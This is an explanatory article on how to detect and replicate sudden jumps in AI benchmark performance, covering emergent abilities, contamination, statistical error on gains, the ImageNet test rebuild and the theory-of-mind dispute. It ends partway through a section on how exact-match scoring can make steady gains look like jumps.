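# Testing sudden jumps in AI performance on new test items and independently trained models

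## What a sudden jump in AI performance is

Developers use benchmarks to measure what an AI system can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, problems or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, covers 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Researchers plot benchmark scores against the model's size, how far its training has gone, or its release date.

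For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of these plots climb fairly steadily. The steadiest measure is the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. As developers add computing power, the loss falls along a smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Scores on individual benchmarks are less regular, and can stay near the level of guessing for a long time and then rise sharply. A jump, or discontinuity, is a change in measured performance much larger than expected from the preceding trend.

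### Across model sizes

Size here means either the number of parameters (the values in the network that training sets) or the amount of arithmetic used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The best-known claims about jumps concern size and go back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On a plot of performance against size, performance stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random.

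Arithmetic is the standard example of a sudden jump. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero at its smaller sizes, but its score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (about 2 × 10²² training FLOPs). The score of Google's LaMDA rose only at 68 billion parameters. The thresholds that Wei and colleagues list range from 40 million parameters, where writing out the working began to help LaMDA with eight-digit addition, to 540 billion, for Google's PaLM.

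The definition drew attention because nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. A dangerous ability could appear in the same way, which matters to anyone who bases safety measures on the capability they expect of the next model.

Researchers still dispute how much of a sudden jump comes from the models and how much from the scoring rules. It also depends partly on how far apart the tested model sizes are. PaLM came in versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an ability first seen at 540 billion may have appeared at any size above 62 billion, a nearly ninefold range. The paper's first author, Wei, accepts in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that testing enough sizes might show a gradual rise instead of a jump. But he replies that developers don't train that many sizes, and that the flat scores below the threshold still couldn't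 be used to predict the rise above it. He contrasts this with GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which researchers can predict from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Other behaviours, he writes, can't be predicted even from models trained with half the compute.

### During one training run

A training run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point. The model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. Testing the checkpoints in order shows how a single model's performance changes during training, while its size stays constant.

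*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a clear case of a sudden jump in Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a test of whether it prefers sentences in which the verb agrees with the subject. Its accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, after 128 million training tokens to more than 90 per cent after 4 billion. The last checkpoint studied came at 286 billion tokens, so this rise took place in about the first 1.4 per cent of the training examined. OLMo-1B, a comparable model with a different training recipe, improved in stages, at about 2 billion tokens and again at about 4 billion, before levelling off near 33 billion.

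A more extreme pattern is called grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial datasets that a short algorithm can generate. Some networks fitted their training examples but kept failing on unseen ones, then much later went from chance to perfect accuracy on the unseen ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, reports that the mechanism for the general solution develops gradually while the test score stays flat, and that the score jumps only once the network relies on this mechanism instead of memorised answers. A sudden jump in the score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network changed suddenly. The survey also warns that grokking occurs almost exclusively in closed, artificial tasks, and that nobody has shown that its quantitative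 findings apply to the training of large language models.

Large models also sometimes change abruptly during training. One example involves induction heads, small components that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern in a text and copy what followed it. In the models that Barez and colleagues describe, these components formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became sharply better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. The overall loss curve had only a small bump there, because an average over all text hides a change in one ability. Since abilities can change this abruptly, a developer who tests a half-trained model and finds nothing worrying has limited assurance about the finished one.

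### Across release dates

The third kind of plot shows performance over calendar time, and each point is usually the best system available on that date. The systems come from different companies and differ in size, training data and method at once, so a jump between them is harder to explain than a jump across model sizes or within one training run. News reports are often about this kind of jump.

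The research group AI Impacts measured sudden jumps in years so that it could compare them across very different technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines the size of a discontinuity as how many years early the progress came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

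By this measure, nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight. Twenty of the 38 trends that the group examined contained at least one jump of ten years or more, though the group had picked trends that looked likely to contain them. Neither of the two AI trends contained one. AlexNet, the neural network that many people remember as a breakthrough for winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, was a jump of less than ten years relative to the previous two years of results. No new chess program between 1984 and 2018 made a ten-year jump either.

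### A change of level and a change of slope

A trend can break in two ways, through a change in level or a change in slope. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has risen by five points a year, from 10 to 15, 20 and 25, and the next year's best is 45. Nobody can tell that year which change has happened. If the best scores in the following two years are 50 and 55, the level has changed, and scores are now 15 points above the old line but still grow by five a year. If they are 65 and 85, the slope has changed, and scores now grow by twenty points a year, so the gap to the old line widens from 15 points to 30 and then 45. A forecaster who overlooks a change in level is wrong by a constant amount, while the error from overlooking a change in slope grows every year.

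The history of technology has examples of both. AI Impacts found that the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years shortly after it, which is a change of slope. The discovery of the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ in 1987 produced both a jump and a change of slope. It raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of progress, and the record then grew by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

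Statisticians separate the two with segmented regression, which fits one line before a breakpoint and another after it:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 T X + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score, $T$ is time counted from the breakpoint, and $X$ is 0 before the breakpoint and 1 after it. $\beta_1$ is the slope before the breakpoint, $\beta_2$ is the sudden change of level, $\beta_3$ is the change of slope, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the lines don't fit. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* points out that estimating a change of slope takes at least two measurements on each side of the breakpoint. With only two on a side, a straight line fits them exactly, so they can't be used to estimate the noise. For a recent jump in AI performance, there are often only about two measurements after the breakpoint.

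### A score for suddenness

Across model sizes there is a simpler tool, which comes from BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Scores on most of the tasks improved smoothly with size. On others they stayed near zero and then leapt, which the BIG-bench researchers called breakthrough behaviour. To rank the tasks they devised a score, breakthroughness, whose formula Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, restate:

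$$B = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i)\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1} - y_i)^2}}$$

The $y_i$ are the scores in order of model size. The numerator is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. The denominator is the size of a typical step in score from one model to the next, calculated as the square root of the median squared step. The result is large when the total rise is many times bigger than a typical step, which happens when most of the rise comes in a single step.

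Two invented curves, each with five model sizes and each going from 2 to 60, give very different results.

| Curve | Scores | Squared steps | Median | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, then a leap | 2, 3, 2, 4, 60 | 1, 1, 4, 3136 | 2.5 | 58 ÷ 1.58 ≈ 37 |
| Steady climb | 2, 16, 31, 45, 60 | 196, 225, 196, 225 | 210.5 | 58 ÷ 14.5 ≈ 4 |

The leaping curve scores high on breakthroughness because the median ignores its one huge step. BIG-bench's companion score, linearity, uses the mean of the squared steps instead, so the huge step dominates the denominator. The leaping curve gets about 2 on linearity, and the steady one again gets about 4. If the first four scores were all exactly 2, breakthroughness would be undefined, because the median step would be zero and the formula would divide by it.

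A more serious limitation is that each of the five scores comes from one training run, and all five come from the same set of items.

### What one run and one set of items leave open

A number called the random seed fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's initial values and the order of its training data. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model, and sometimes a very different one. Suppose a second run at the fourth size of the leaping curve scored 40 rather than 4. The scores would then be 2, 3, 2, 40, 60, and breakthroughness would drop from 37 to about 4, the same as for the steady climb. Using one seed at every size doesn't prevent this, because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the initial values that a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. They also observe that scaling plots usually rest on a single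 run per size.

The obvious reason is cost, since a run series (a set of models trained by one recipe at several sizes or saved at several points in training) is expensive even with one seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) is a rare exception. It added 45 runs to the Pythia series, which includes the grammar example, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. But adding seeds doesn't change the recipe, and a jump may be peculiar to one model family, meaning models from one developer that share architecture and training data, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. Wei and colleagues counted 14 BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near random, while PaLM with 62 billion scored above random. They suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might explain this, but nobody had tested the differences one by one.

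Test items can also be contaminated, meaning that they or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) counts both verbatim and reworded copies. Keeping them out is difficult because a new benchmark soon spreads to the code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets from which developers collect training text. Contamination can also look like a sudden jump in performance between model sizes. Larger models can memorise more text word for word, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes, so leaked answers may raise a large model's score but barely change that of a small model trained on the same data.

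Replicating a jump means checking whether it also appears on other items that test the same ability and in other models, either from new seeds or from other families.

The early results on Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model understands what a word means in its setting, show why sudden jumps need testing on both new items and independently trained models. The largest GPT-3 model, given several worked examples in its prompt, scored about 55 per cent on the benchmark's development items, slightly better than guessing. That advantage disappeared on the separate test items. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, and its score rose clearly above chance at 540 billion parameters.

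## How a replication on new items and new models is designed

In the Word in Context example, checking new items and checking a different model rule out different explanations of a jump, so a replication needs to keep the two checks separate. Crossing old and new items with old and new models gives four tests.

| | Original models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Original items | If the jump survives, the measurement is repeatable. If it fails, the jump came from random variation in the answers or a mistake in the scoring. | If the jump survives, it isn't peculiar to one training run or one developer, though leaked or faulty items could still explain it. If it fails, the original models were lucky or unusual. |
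| New items | If the jump survives, the original models' gain extends beyond the items that first showed it. If it fails, the likely causes are leaked answers, a lucky choice of task, or new items that differ in kind or difficulty. | If the jump survives, neither the original items nor the original models can explain it. If it fails, the cause could be either. |

Repeating the original test is useful because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so one model can get different scores on the same items. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that one model's scores can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Sometimes the original test can't be repeated. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) returned to a 2023 experiment but had to use other models because the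 only one it had tested was no longer in service.

Changing the items and the models together saves work if the jump appears again. If it doesn't, the researcher has to test each change separately.

Some combinations of results are more informative than any single test. If new models also jump on the old items, but no model jumps on new ones, something about the old items is producing the jump, perhaps answers that leaked to several developers. If the original models jump on both sets of items and other developers' models jump on neither, the ability is probably real but depends on how one developer builds its models.

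### The gain on old items minus the gain on new items

Call the earlier or smaller model A and the later or larger one B. On each set of items, the gain is B's average score minus A's:

$$G_{\text{old}} = \bar{s}_{B,\text{old}} - \bar{s}_{A,\text{old}} \qquad G_{\text{new}} = \bar{s}_{B,\text{new}} - \bar{s}_{A,\text{new}}$$

A replication mainly measures the difference between these gains, $\Delta = G_{\text{old}} - G_{\text{new}}$. If $\Delta$ is zero, the whole gain carried over to the new items, and if $\Delta$ equals $G_{\text{old}}$, none of it did. The comparison uses gains rather than raw scores because a new set is often a little harder or easier than the old one. That shifts both models' scores in the same direction, so much of the shift cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

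Since each score comes from a limited sample of items, $\Delta$ has a standard error, which is the typical size of its random error. The old and new sets are separate samples, so their errors combine as squares:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(G_{\text{old}})^2 + \mathrm{SE}(G_{\text{new}})^2}$$

For the standard error of each gain, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that applies when both models answer the same items:

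$$\mathrm{SE}(G) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If answers are either right or wrong, the score of a model that gets a share $\bar{s}$ of $n$ items right has a standard error of $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. The correlation $r$ is high when the two models tend to succeed on the same items.

In an invented case with 500 old items, 500 new ones and a correlation of 0.4 between the two models' item scores, model A scores 40 per cent on the old items and model B scores 70. On the new items they score 35 and 60. The gains are 30 and 25 points, each with a standard error of about 2.3 or 2.4, so the difference between them, $\Delta$, is 5 points with a standard error of 3.3. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, about two standard errors either side, runs from −1.5 to 11.5. Most of the gain has clearly survived, but it may or may not have shrunk,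 since the data are consistent with anything from no loss to a loss of more than a third.

A replication would need about 1,700 items in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop. Many benchmarks are far smaller, such as HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that if a model gets half of those items right, that single score has a standard error of 4 points.

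These formulas assume that the items are independent. In the reading test DROP, many questions share one passage, so a model that misreads the passage may get several wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP was about three times as large as the one that ignores this grouping.

The formulas also leave out differences between training runs. If B is unusually strong because of a lucky training run, it will probably do well on both sets, and that advantage will largely cancel out of $\Delta$. Readers therefore can't infer from a small $\Delta$ whether another run of the same recipe would have jumped too.

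### The largest gain among many

Researchers usually examine a jump because it stood out among many results, and picking the largest result exaggerates it. Suppose two equally skilled models would each get 37 per cent of items right in the long run on each of 200 tasks, about as many as BIG-bench contains. For each task, each model answers its own independently drawn set of 50 items.

The standard error of one score is √(0.37 × 0.63 / 50), or 6.8 points, and the standard error of the difference between two scores is √2 times as large, or 9.7 points. The largest of 200 random differences is typically about 2.7 standard errors above zero, or 26 points. On some task, one model will therefore seem to have jumped from, say, 24 to 50 per cent. That difference would look statistically significant if it were tested as if it were the only task.

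The models are equally skilled, so the expected gain on fresh items for the same task is zero. With only 50 fresh items, the measured gain would still fall between about −19 and +19 points in 95 per cent of cases, so the replication needs many more items than the original test.

The error is smaller if both models answer the same 50 items, because neither gets an easier set. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the standard error of each difference falls from 9.7 to 6.8 points, and the largest of the 200 apparent gains falls from about 26 points to about 18, but the expected gain on new items is still zero. Chance still affects the differences, through the answers themselves and through items that happen to suit one of the models.

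In this example $\Delta$ would be around 26 points even though no answer had leaked, so a gain that shrinks on new items isn't enough to show contamination. To tell luck from contamination, a researcher can first split the old items at random, then search for jumps in one half and measure the gain in the other. A gain that disappears in the second half was luck, while one that holds there but disappears on newly written items needs another explanation, such as a leak or a difference between the old and new items.

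### Kinds of new item

New items can differ from the old ones a little or a lot. In this table the mildest test comes first.

| New items | What they rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Old items in new words | Recall of the exact wording | Recall of the answer or the method |
| Items freshly written to the old recipe | Recall of the particular items, as long as nobody has published the new ones | Training on the test task, meaning practice on the same kind of material |
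| Items dated after training | Recall of the items, even if they are public now | Training on the test task, and changes in topic or difficulty over time |
| Private items | Recall by later models too, and repeated adjustment of a model to the items | Training on the test task, and leaks while outsiders run the test |
| Items from a different benchmark | Skills tied to one test's format | Whether a failure has anything to do with the original jump |

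Whether a test item counts as new depends on its date and on whether it has been kept private. New problems written by the same method as an older set, like the school mathematics problems that researchers later used, become ordinary public items once they are published. Items that postdate one model's training may be in the next model's training data. Some benchmark owners now keep sets of items private to avoid this.

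Failure on a benchmark very different from the original has many possible causes, so the more severe test isn't always the more informative one. If a model's gain in arithmetic doesn't carry over to physics problems, its arithmetic may still be sound. A researcher who suspects leaked answers learns more from new items that resemble the old ones as closely as possible.

Rewording an item can be a much harder test if it also reverses the correct answer. A model that recalls the old answer would answer a simple paraphrase correctly but get the reversed item wrong.

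### Why a lower score can go with an undiminished gain

The best-known test on new items comes from image recognition. For almost ten years, researchers had measured progress on the same images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This raised the suspicion that they had gradually fitted their programs to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedure to build a new test set. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 new images.

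Every model scored lower on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, fell from 56.5 to 44.0. By the measure that the ImageNet contest used, the best model's drop was equal to about five years of progress.

The best model's lead over AlexNet, however, held on the new images. It was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 points on the new ones, so $\Delta$ is −1.8 points. The standard error of $\Delta$ is about 0.7 points, and accounting for the use of the same images for both models would reduce it. The models' ranking barely changed. Across all models, each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a test with smaller images that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, each point corresponded to 1.7 points.

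To find the cause of the lower scores, they split the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

$L$ is an error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the larger image populations they were drawn from. The first part is the benefit from fitting models to the old test, the second is the difference in difficulty between the populations, and the third is chance variation from sampling the new test set.

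Chance variation was too small to matter, since 10,000 images put a score within about one point of its true value. Fitting to the old test should have hurt later models most, because their developers had more chances to adjust them to it, but later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test. The most likely cause was therefore a difference in difficulty between the two tests. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out a benefit from fitting that was equal for all models. To do so, they would have needed a second test set that was split off at random when the benchmark was built and kept hidden for years.

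They also showed how easily a new test set can differ in difficulty from the old one. Each photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the named object. For the main test, they matched the distribution of frequencies in the old images, and scores were about 12 points lower than on the old set. When they instead chose the photographs with the highest frequencies, scores were about 2 points higher than on the old set. Both new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

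So matching by selection frequency had not fully worked. The main new set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, against 0.71 for the old images, and by that measure it should have been no harder. In CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old images and on the new ones that were hardest for the models, so the extra difficulty seems to have affected only the models.

Another way to match difficulty is to choose new items on which reference models score the same as on the old ones. The reference models should be ones that can't have been trained on either set, such as models trained before the benchmark existed. The models under test are unsuitable for this because choosing items until their scores matched would hide the difference the researcher is looking for.

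If the difficulty still differs, the size of a gain in points can be misleading. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Each model has a skill $s$, each item has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A model's score is then

$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

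where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Near the bottom and top of the curve, a given difference in skill changes the score by fewer points than it does in the middle.

If the new items are harder by an amount that lowers the number inside the brackets by 0.5, a rise from 80 to 95 per cent on the old items becomes a rise from 63 to 87 per cent on the new ones, so the gain grows from 15 points to 24. A rise from 5 to 20 per cent becomes a rise from about 2 to 9 per cent, so the gain falls by half. Nothing has leaked in either case, and the difference in skill is the same. Many reported jumps start near the bottom of the scale, where slightly harder items can make half of a real jump look false. Converting the scores with the inverse of $\Phi$ before subtracting corrects for this. In this model, the converted gain is the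 same on both sets when they have the same spread of difficulty.

### The dispute over theory of mind

Altered items were central to a dispute about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. Psychologists test it in children with false-belief stories. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands beliefs will expect Sam to think the bag contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the child must predict where John will look for it.

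In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave successive models 40 tasks of this kind. Models from before 2020 solved almost none, and the first GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent. GPT-3.5 (November 2022) solved 90 per cent, and GPT-4 (March 2023) solved 95 per cent. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

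Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took one story of each type and made four small changes to each, so that the character should no longer hold the false belief. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. It gave 98 per cent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In the cat story, it gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box. But with the transparent bag, a differently worded prompt about what Sam loves eating made popcorn the likelier answer, by 58 per cent to 36.

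Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it knows 99 per cent of multiplication, because the failure suggests it never learned the method. Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. He added that GPT-3.5 might have misunderstood transparency rather than beliefs.

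One failure on a simple variation is good evidence that a model isn't using a general method. But Ullman tried more changes than he described in detail, and picking out failures exaggerates them just as picking out gains does. Testing whether a jump survives such changes requires altering every task in the same way.

Kosinski made such a test in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (final version 2024). He revised the stories and gave each task three control versions in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. He then added a reversed copy of all four versions, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. With two prompts per story, a model had to give 16 correct answers to solve one task. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written the original stories for the study, so the models couldn't have memorised them from older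 experiments.

| Model | Tasks solved, 2023 version | Tasks solved, stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci-002 (January 2022) | 70% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, davinci-003 (November 2022) | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 95% | 75% |

GPT-3.5's score fell 30 points with the revised stories and another 40 with the controls, so Ullman was right about that model. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by only 5 points on the original tasks, which were too easy to separate the two models, but by 55 points on the stricter ones. The stricter test therefore still shows a jump, but it comes later, between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

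Part of the jump's size may come from the scoring rule, which counts a task as solved only if all 16 answers are right. A modest improvement on single questions could therefore look like a sudden jump. If a model's answers were independent, raising its accuracy on each from 90 to 98 per cent would raise the share of tasks solved from 19 to 72 per cent. Answers to related stories aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

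*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a separate study that used altered items, found one false success and one misleading failure. It compared GPT models and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a range of tests. LLaMA2 beat people only at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. This advantage proved illusory when the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew. LLaMA2 may simply have been biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know. GPT-4 had done badly on the same test, but mainly because it tended not to commit to a conclusion.

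Trott and colleagues later gave 192 short passages, written for the 2023 experiment, to 41 models that anyone can download. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. The best model chose the right location in 74.5 per cent of passages, about the same as GPT-3 in earlier work. People chose it in 82.7 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy rose fairly gradually, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The models were mostly small, the largest with about 32 billion parameters, so the result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-4.

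An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested whether knowing an object's true location distorts a model's judgement of where an absent character will look. GPT-5 assigned a probability of almost 100 per cent to the correct container in every condition. GPT-4o, an older and less capable model, assigned it only 43 per cent when it didn't know the object's true location.

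However, the experiment adapted a study published in 2007, and models now recognise such tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models sometimes identify a story in their reasoning as a classic false-belief test, which might let them answer by matching a pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes leading models' performance as brittle when the format changes slightly. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for controls like those researchers use with animals, to test for other explanations such as learned associations.

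A test in a different format avoids the familiar stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play two games in which winning depends on predicting an opponent who is also adapting. In one, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human players in this game and did better than them in the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors. With the same plain instructions, GPT-4.1 and the tested models from Google and DeepSeek earned much less than people in the employee game.

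These results are evidence of a real and large improvement since GPT-3.5 on tasks that require tracking beliefs. They don't establish whether the models track beliefs the way people do. The games also show that strong results from one developer's model don't necessarily extend to other developers' models from the same period.

### How independent two models are

How independent the new models need to be depends on which explanation of the jump the replication is testing. If the jump may have been due to chance in the original training run, new runs with different random seeds are enough, and the data and recipe should stay the same. If something in the training data may have caused the jump, the new models need different data. If the whole recipe is in question, they should come from another developer.

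Trott and colleagues' 41 models belong to only five families, and many come in pairs, with one version from before and one from after further training to follow instructions. The best performers were all versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters. Counting these versions as separate successes would exaggerate the evidence, as counting every DROP question separately does.

Survey statisticians use a simple correction for this. With $n$ models in equal families of $m$, and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same family, the equivalent number of independent models is

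$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 41 models in five families, $m$ is about 8. If the correlation were 0.5, an invented but plausible value, the 41 models would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

Models from different developers are not always independent either. Developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so a benchmark whose answers are online may end up in all of their training data. Some train a new model on the output of an existing one (distillation), which can pass on the existing model's strengths and errors. Developers also try to score well on the same well-known benchmarks. If several start training on similar material in the same year, their models' scores will jump together, even if each improvement is narrow.

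Adding more models with the same leak or the same practice doesn't help. New items can expose a shared leak, and a different benchmark can expose shared practice. Distillation is harder for outsiders to detect because developers of closed models often don't disclose how they trained them. One warning sign is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Recht and colleagues noticed that many of their image networks shared errors on CIFAR-10, and took this as a possible sign that the networks were rather similar.

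### What to fix beforehand

Researchers need to write down the main design choices before anyone tests a model on the new items. If they can change the test after seeing the results, they can usually find a version in which the jump appears again or one in which it does not.

Researchers set the scoring rule first, including whether partly correct answers count and how to score answers in an unexpected form. Kosinski's rule of 16 correct answers per task is strict but clear. If researchers chose between that rule and the average over single questions after seeing the results of both, they could make the same jump look larger or smaller.

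Even the spacing in a prompt can change a model's answer. Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper because an accidental double space had changed GPT-3.5's answer in one story from popcorn to chocolate. Larger changes to the prompt can alter a study's conclusion. In Sohail and colleagues' employee game, GPT-4.1 had an average payoff of 18.5 with plain instructions, far below the human players. When instructed to predict the opponent's move first, it averaged 27.8, which didn't differ significantly from the human players' payoff. Either prompt is acceptable, but a comparison that used the first for the old model and the second for the new one would show a jump caused by the prompt.

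The replication also has to use the same harness (the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test) and the same budget (the time, computing power and attempts allowed for each item). A model that solves 37 per cent of items in one attempt would solve 84 per cent with the best of four independent attempts. If a new model can't run under the old conditions, the researcher can test the old model under the new ones.

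Finally, the plan should state what size of gain will count as success. A $\Delta$ that doesn't differ significantly from zero isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, to check that the method doesn't detect a change.

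For a jump, a reasonable rule might be that the new gain must be at least half the old one. The jump then passes if $G_{\text{new}} - \tfrac{1}{2}G_{\text{old}}$ is above zero by more than its random error. In the invented case with gains of 30 and 25 points, this difference is 10 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the jump passes easily. If the rule had required 90 per cent of the old gain, the same results would have been inconclusive.

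## Arithmetic and other emergent abilities, measured again

The 2022 claim about emergent abilities rested on plots like the one for GPT-3's arithmetic. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* describes that curve as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found the same shape in BIG-bench tasks such as unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), a notation for speech sounds. Wei collected many more examples in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. Other researchers have since rescored the models' answers, tested the models on more items and trained new ones to see whether the jumps still appear.

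### The same ability at different sizes

Accuracy on arithmetic jumped in both GPT-3 and LaMDA, which different companies trained, so an accident in one training run can't explain the jump. But LaMDA needed about five times as many parameters and about five times as much training compute as GPT-3. Longer numbers also required larger models. GPT-3 began to add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit numbers only at 175 billion.

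Gopher and Chinchilla, two model families from DeepMind, both rose above guessing on a large group of MMLU subjects at about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs of training compute. The Gopher model had 280 billion parameters, while the Chinchilla model, which was trained on more text, had only 70 billion. This ability therefore has no critical number of parameters. PaLM with 62 billion parameters succeeded on 14 tasks that larger models had failed, and it had also used less compute than those models, which is evidence against a critical amount of compute as well.

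Thresholds also fall as training methods improve. Training on written instructions at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold isn't a fixed property of an ability.

The results across model families support a sharp rise, but not a fixed model size at which it happens. The scoring could still have produced the rise, because all the families answered the same items under the same scoring rules. A rule that makes gradual improvement look like a jump would do so in every family.

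### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues themselves noted that giving credit only for exact answers could hide small improvements. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this idea into a mathematical model with testable predictions.

They start from the scaling law for the loss per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters:

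$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)} = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

This also rises smoothly with size. But suppose the answer has $k$ tokens and the scoring rule demands all of them. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability $p^k$. The average number of wrong tokens is $k(1-p)$. For a five-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

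| Chance of getting each token right | Whole answer right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 3 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

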